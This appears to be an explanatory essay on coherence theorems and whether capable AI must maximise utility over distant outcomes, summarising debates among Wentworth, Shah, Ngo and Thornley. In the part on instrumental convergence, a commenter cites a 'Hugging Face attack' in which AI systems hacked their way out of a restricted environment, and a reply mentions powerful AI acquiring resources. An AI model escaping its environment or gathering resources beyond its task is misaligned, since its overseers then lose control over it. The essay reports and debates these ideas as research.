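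Byrnes regards this as mostly a technicality, because different routes do lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. His example is an agent that cares what a historical ledger says in 2050. The agent can do as it likes for 25 years, then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent really cares about the path, and that the ledger is just a way of building such an agent.

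Wentworth called the point about trees "technically correct", but added that the theorem assumes the agent can see the whole state. No real agent can see the position and speed of every molecule, so applying the theorem at that level would require a model in which the agent sees only part of the state.

### Approximation and partial observation

Wentworth says that the theorem "extends pretty easily" to policies that are only nearly optimal. Suppose that from every state the agent finishes within a small amount ε of the best possible score. If it makes opposite choices between A and B, the final states it reaches from them can differ in score, but by at most ε.

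These differences add up along a chain. Suppose opposite choices link 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to 99. For an optimal agent, all 100 numbers must score the same. If ε is one point, each number's score can equal the number itself without breaking any link's limit, and the two ends of the chain are then 99 points apart. For the agent that always stays put, no two scores can differ by more than ε, because its choices link every pair of states directly. With the cookie, carrot and pizza, the limit is 2ε. The approximate theorem therefore constrains the scores much less when the final states are linked only by long chains.

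The proof needs little change when an action's result is uncertain, because the values become averages over the possible results, but it fails when the current state is uncertain. Suppose a corridor forks at the far end, with a prize on the left or the right and a sign at the entrance that shows which. An agent reads the sign, walks to the fork and turns towards the prize. Someone who records only the agent's position sees it turn left on some days and right on others from the same spot, so it seems to make opposite choices even though it gets the prize every time.

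The value of standing at the fork also depends on what the agent knows. If the prize is worth one point and is equally likely to be on either side, the fork is worth 1 to an agent that has read the sign and ½ to one that hasn't. The calculation has to account for how the agent remembers, too. In the August post, the agent has no memory apart from the state, so it would have to store information in the world, for example by leaving a mark on the floor. Wentworth suggests that a more realistic theorem would give the agent a separate memory.

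The usual remedy in decision theory is to attach values to the agent's beliefs, which are the probabilities it gives to the possible states. A Bellman equation then relates the value of one set of beliefs to the value of the next. But an outside observer sees only the agent's behaviour, and Wentworth would like a theorem that derives both its probabilities and its values from that behaviour. This is harder because different combinations of probabilities and values can explain the same behaviour. An agent that always turns left without reading the sign may want the prize and be sure it is on the left, or it may just want to end up on the left.

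## Utility maximisation, goal-directedness and the critics of coherence theorems

Calling an agent a utility maximiser predicts nothing about it if every possible behaviour fits some goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Wentworth's model is partly an answer to it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

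Shah starts from an agent's complete policy. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise

Over ten turns, an agent scores 10, the maximum, if it always follows the policy, and loses a point each time it departs from it. A commenter pointed out that if one departure could make the game last longer, the agent might give up a point now to collect several later. Scoring everything after the first departure as 0 fixes this.

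Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent whose policy came from a random generator. All three maximise expected utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit them, but none has a goal in the ordinary sense. Intelligence alone doesn't give an agent a goal either, since an agent might predict the future very accurately and not use its predictions when it acts. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

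In a later comment, Shah described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way of summarising many choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and an agent without circular preferences can replace 45 decisions with one ranked list. The theorem extends this to gambles, so that ten numbers are enough to determine every choice between the infinitely many gambles over ten outcomes. Any outcome can have any number, though, and how dangerous an AI is depends on which outcomes have high numbers.

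### The payoff hidden in a failed check

Wentworth accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but he replies that coherence concerns utility over something specific, which in his model is the final state. Shah's function instead rewards each action as the agent takes it. Without those rewards, the agent that always stays put fits only the trivial goal. Wentworth concludes in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that coherence is a real constraint only on long-term planning, since even a rock can be said to maximise short-term utility.

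A reader asked what the difference was between the near and the far future, and Wentworth answered with a derivation. Let r(s, t) be the short-term utility of being in state s at time t. The value of a state is then that payoff plus the best value at the next step:

V(s, t) = r(s, t) + max V(s′, t + 1)

Rearranging gives

r(s, t) = V(s, t) − max V(s′, t + 1)

So for any table of values whatever, we can work out payoffs that make it correct. (Wentworth's comment has the two terms on the right the other way round, which reverses the sign of every payoff.)

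The right-hand side is also the amount by which the local check fails. In the number game, the corrupted entry for 97 was 50 when the best next entry was 99, so it needs a payoff of −49. The corruption also made two entries one step earlier fail the check, those for 98 and 95, which need payoffs of 1 and 2. All the others need none. With these payoffs, the damaged cache is correct for a different goal, and the agent avoids 97 at time 9 because of the payoff of −49.

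The same formula explains why adding 5 to every time-9 entry did no harm. That change amounts to a payoff of −5 in every state at time 8 and +5 in every state at time 9. Every route through both times collects both payoffs, so they cancel. A failed check changes what the agent should do only if the total payoff differs between routes.

### Why an agent would care about distant outcomes

Wentworth's reply leaves Shah's main question open. When a commenter proposed restricting utility functions to states of the world, Shah asked why an AI should have such preferences. One possible good reason is that people will want systems that pursue goals. But any such reason would already be an argument for goal-directed behaviour, and it wouldn't come from a coherence theorem.

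Wentworth's claim is conditional and doesn't contradict this. He argues that if a system makes and carries out long-term plans, it must behave approximately as though it were maximising utility over things far away from it. He thinks people who object that "anything maximises something" usually don't know what coherence means, but he exempts Shah, who had told him that the point was misleading in isolation and served a different argument.

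Grace shifts the disagreement by treating coherence as a force. On that view, the arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards having goals, but they don't prove that an AI has them. Whether the pressure is strong enough to produce goals depends on how people build and train the system, which commenters discussed under Shah's post in 2026.

One commenter wrote that Shah had missed how the original argument works. In the commenter's view, reinforcement learning usually scores behaviour by later outcomes, so it penalises circular strategies, and natural selection does much the same to organisms. An agent could in theory prefer histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference. As evidence, the commenter cited the Hugging Face attack, in which AI systems hacked their way out of a restricted environment. The commenter argued that systems with arbitrary preferences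 about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

A reply split the argument in two. The first part has to show that the agent cares about outcomes. The second shows that a very capable agent of that kind will do alarming things, such as acquiring resources it can use for almost any goal. Shah's point was only that the second part is not enough. The reply's writer agreed that training can make an agent care about outcomes, and developers already train AI systems on results. The writer strongly expects future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knows of no airtight proof and thinks this gap matters for anyone trying to make such systems safe.

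The reply seems right here, but whether a system trained on results comes to value them, and in which situations, is an empirical question. Shah's expectations also changed for an empirical reason. Shah came to see deep reinforcement learning as a more plausible route to powerful AI, and thinks it is likely to produce goal-directed systems.

Arepo (2026) criticises the second part in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate aims is too vague to have made real predictions. Arepo also criticises the use of this idea to explain the Hugging Face attack.

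### Goals that depend on the path

Richard Ngo, later the mentor of the March 2024 project on measuring coherence, largely sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, among outcomes of which it will get only one. Predictions about AI concern behaviour over time, so Ngo considers two ways to extend the conditions to such behaviour.

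In Wentworth's first definition, an outcome is a snapshot of the world, and each snapshot has a fixed value. The utility of being in a snapshot is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from then on. A coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. In his second definition, an outcome is the whole history of the world from beginning to end.

Ngo applies both senses of "outcome" to a version of the circular taxi ride, in which someone pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back, and could have stayed in any of the cities. If outcomes are histories, this person may like histories that include round trips, and no behaviour is ever incoherent. If outcomes are snapshots, the trip is a mistake, because one of the three cities is worth at least as much per day as the other two, and the traveller could stay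 there and save the fares.

Ngo's first definition therefore rules something out even though, unlike Wentworth's model, it allows a payoff at every step. This is because Ngo's payoffs depend only on the state. In Wentworth's derivation they can also change with time, which is enough to make any set of values coherent.

Ngo has two main objections to the first definition. One is that it excludes reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from a snapshot of the world whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested a similar case to Ngo, a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through and wouldn't be content to play only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

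Wentworth's model can handle the book in the same way as the two doors, by adding to the state whether the book has had a reader every year so far. But this extra item may exist only in our description of the world, and we added it because we already knew what she wanted.

Ngo also objects that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, each choice was between different outcomes, so the choices can't conflict. People ignore such differences in everyday life, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to do so. For example, we call someone inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, although the second offer leads to a state that includes a memory of the first.

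Wentworth's argument does not require the agent to return to an earlier state, because a policy in his model includes what the agent would do in states it never visits. Shah has accepted that expected utility maximisation has content if we know such things about an agent, but doubts that it helps when we know only that the agent is intelligent. If every state includes a memory of the route taken to reach it, the states form a tree, and Wentworth's test excludes nothing.

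The theorem gives an exact answer once someone has decided which differences between situations count, and Ngo objects to that decision. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and use Shah's "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, although he stood by his general argument.

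In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Steven Byrnes warned against dividing the world into agents that pursue a long-term goal and uninteresting things like rocks, since people can have long-term goals and also care about how they act along the way. His example is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour and integrity.

Suppose Bob works extra shifts to pay off a debt, but refuses to lie to a customer about his car, even though the sale would clear the debt. If only the final state counts, the shifts imply that being free of debt scores at least as high as being in debt, and the refusal implies the reverse. The two must then score the same, which makes Bob appear indifferent to his debt. We can remove the conflict by putting a large enough penalty on the lie, or by excluding dishonest actions from Bob's options. Wentworth's conditions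 then apply to the remaining options, and Bob's honesty doesn't explain it if he spends money on a series of those that leaves him back where he started.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems. He defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He examined the results usually cited as coherence theorems and found that none fits this definition. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

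Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to switch from any possible world to any other, and no cycle of switches extracts money from the agent. If the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1, or the three switches would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but didn't think the result should be called a coherence theorem, because avoiding such cycles requires much less than maximising expected utility. Shah pointed out that the theorem also assumes completeness, since the function gives an amount for every pair of worlds.

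Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so this is a gap in their preferences. An agent with such a gap can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

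Call the egg with the dollar A+, the egg A and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A and doesn't rank B against either. Let it face three separate choices in Wentworth's model:

| Options | Choice | What the final scores must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ scores at least as much as A |
| A+ or B | B | B scores at least as much as A+ |
| A or B | A | A scores at least as much as B |

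None of these choices goes against the agent's preferences, but together they require all three items to have the same score. If these are the only final states, the policy is incoherent.

The agent can also lose out if the last two choices come one after the other. It gives up A+ for B, then B for A, and finishes with the egg when it could have had the egg and the dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A+ for B keeps B. The rule doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it plans ahead. This is because such an agent would not have given up A+ if everything it could get later were worse.

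Memory doesn't make this agent coherent in Wentworth's sense. Suppose the state before the last choice includes the options the agent has refused. An agent that holds B after refusing A+ keeps B, but one that holds B and has refused nothing may still swap it for A. The three choices in the table all remain, and the three items must still score the same. Yet the agent never finishes with something worse than an item it turned down. This counts against Wentworth's claim that every undominated strategy must be coherent.

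The agent might still lose in one case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it starts with A+ and can swap it for B, or starts with B and can swap it for A. If it would make whichever swap it is offered, it has equal chances of B and A. If it would make neither, it has equal chances of A+ and B, which is the same gamble with a dollar added to the egg. Thornley's rule doesn't help, because the agent has refused nothing before the toss. But if we compare the two plans separately for heads and for tails, the agent doesn't rank the outcomes in either case. Whether it has lost anything depends on which comparison is right, and Wentworth's theorem can't settle that because it doesn't involve chances.

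Wentworth's general answer to theories like Thornley's is that coherence concerns revealed preferences. Whatever other preferences an agent has, it still makes choices, and the theorem applies to those. That is true of the table, where only equal scores fit. But equal scores leave out information that choices can reveal. If we watch the agent for long enough, we may see it take A over B and B over A+, but never A over A+. No scores fit that pattern, because A+ would have to score both higher than A and the same as A.

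### Does the model assume its conclusion?

Another objection is that Wentworth starts with utilities, which a coherence theorem ought to derive. Such theorems usually begin with preferences and use money pumps and Dutch books to derive a utility function from them. A commenter on the August post suggested that assigning utilities to outcomes at the outset begs most of the question, and that this is why Wentworth could do without money pumps.

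Wentworth replied that he uses the utility function to express what it means for something far away to be optimised. He had argued in an earlier post that optimising part of the world amounts to maximising some utility function over it, whether or not a separate agent is responsible. The theorem adds such an agent. The commenter accepted this and said they had misunderstood the post's aim.

They still had a related doubt, which was that for any system, one can look at its distant effects and then choose a utility function that ranks exactly those effects highest. This is true for a single run, since we can declare whatever happened to be the best result. But Wentworth's theorem compares what a policy does from many starting points and already allows every possible scoring of the final states, so a policy that fails its test fails under every nontrivial scoring. This reply gives no reason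 to expect that a capable AI will optimise distant things, and Wentworth and Shah don't disagree about that.

### Incoherence as random error

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses "incoherence" in a sense that has little to do with Bellman equations. It splits the errors of AI models into a systematic part and a part that varies between attempts, and defines incoherence as the varying part's share of the total. In tests of models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. The agent that swaps three foods in a circle would score 0 on this measure if its choices counted as errors, because it makes the same choices on every attempt.
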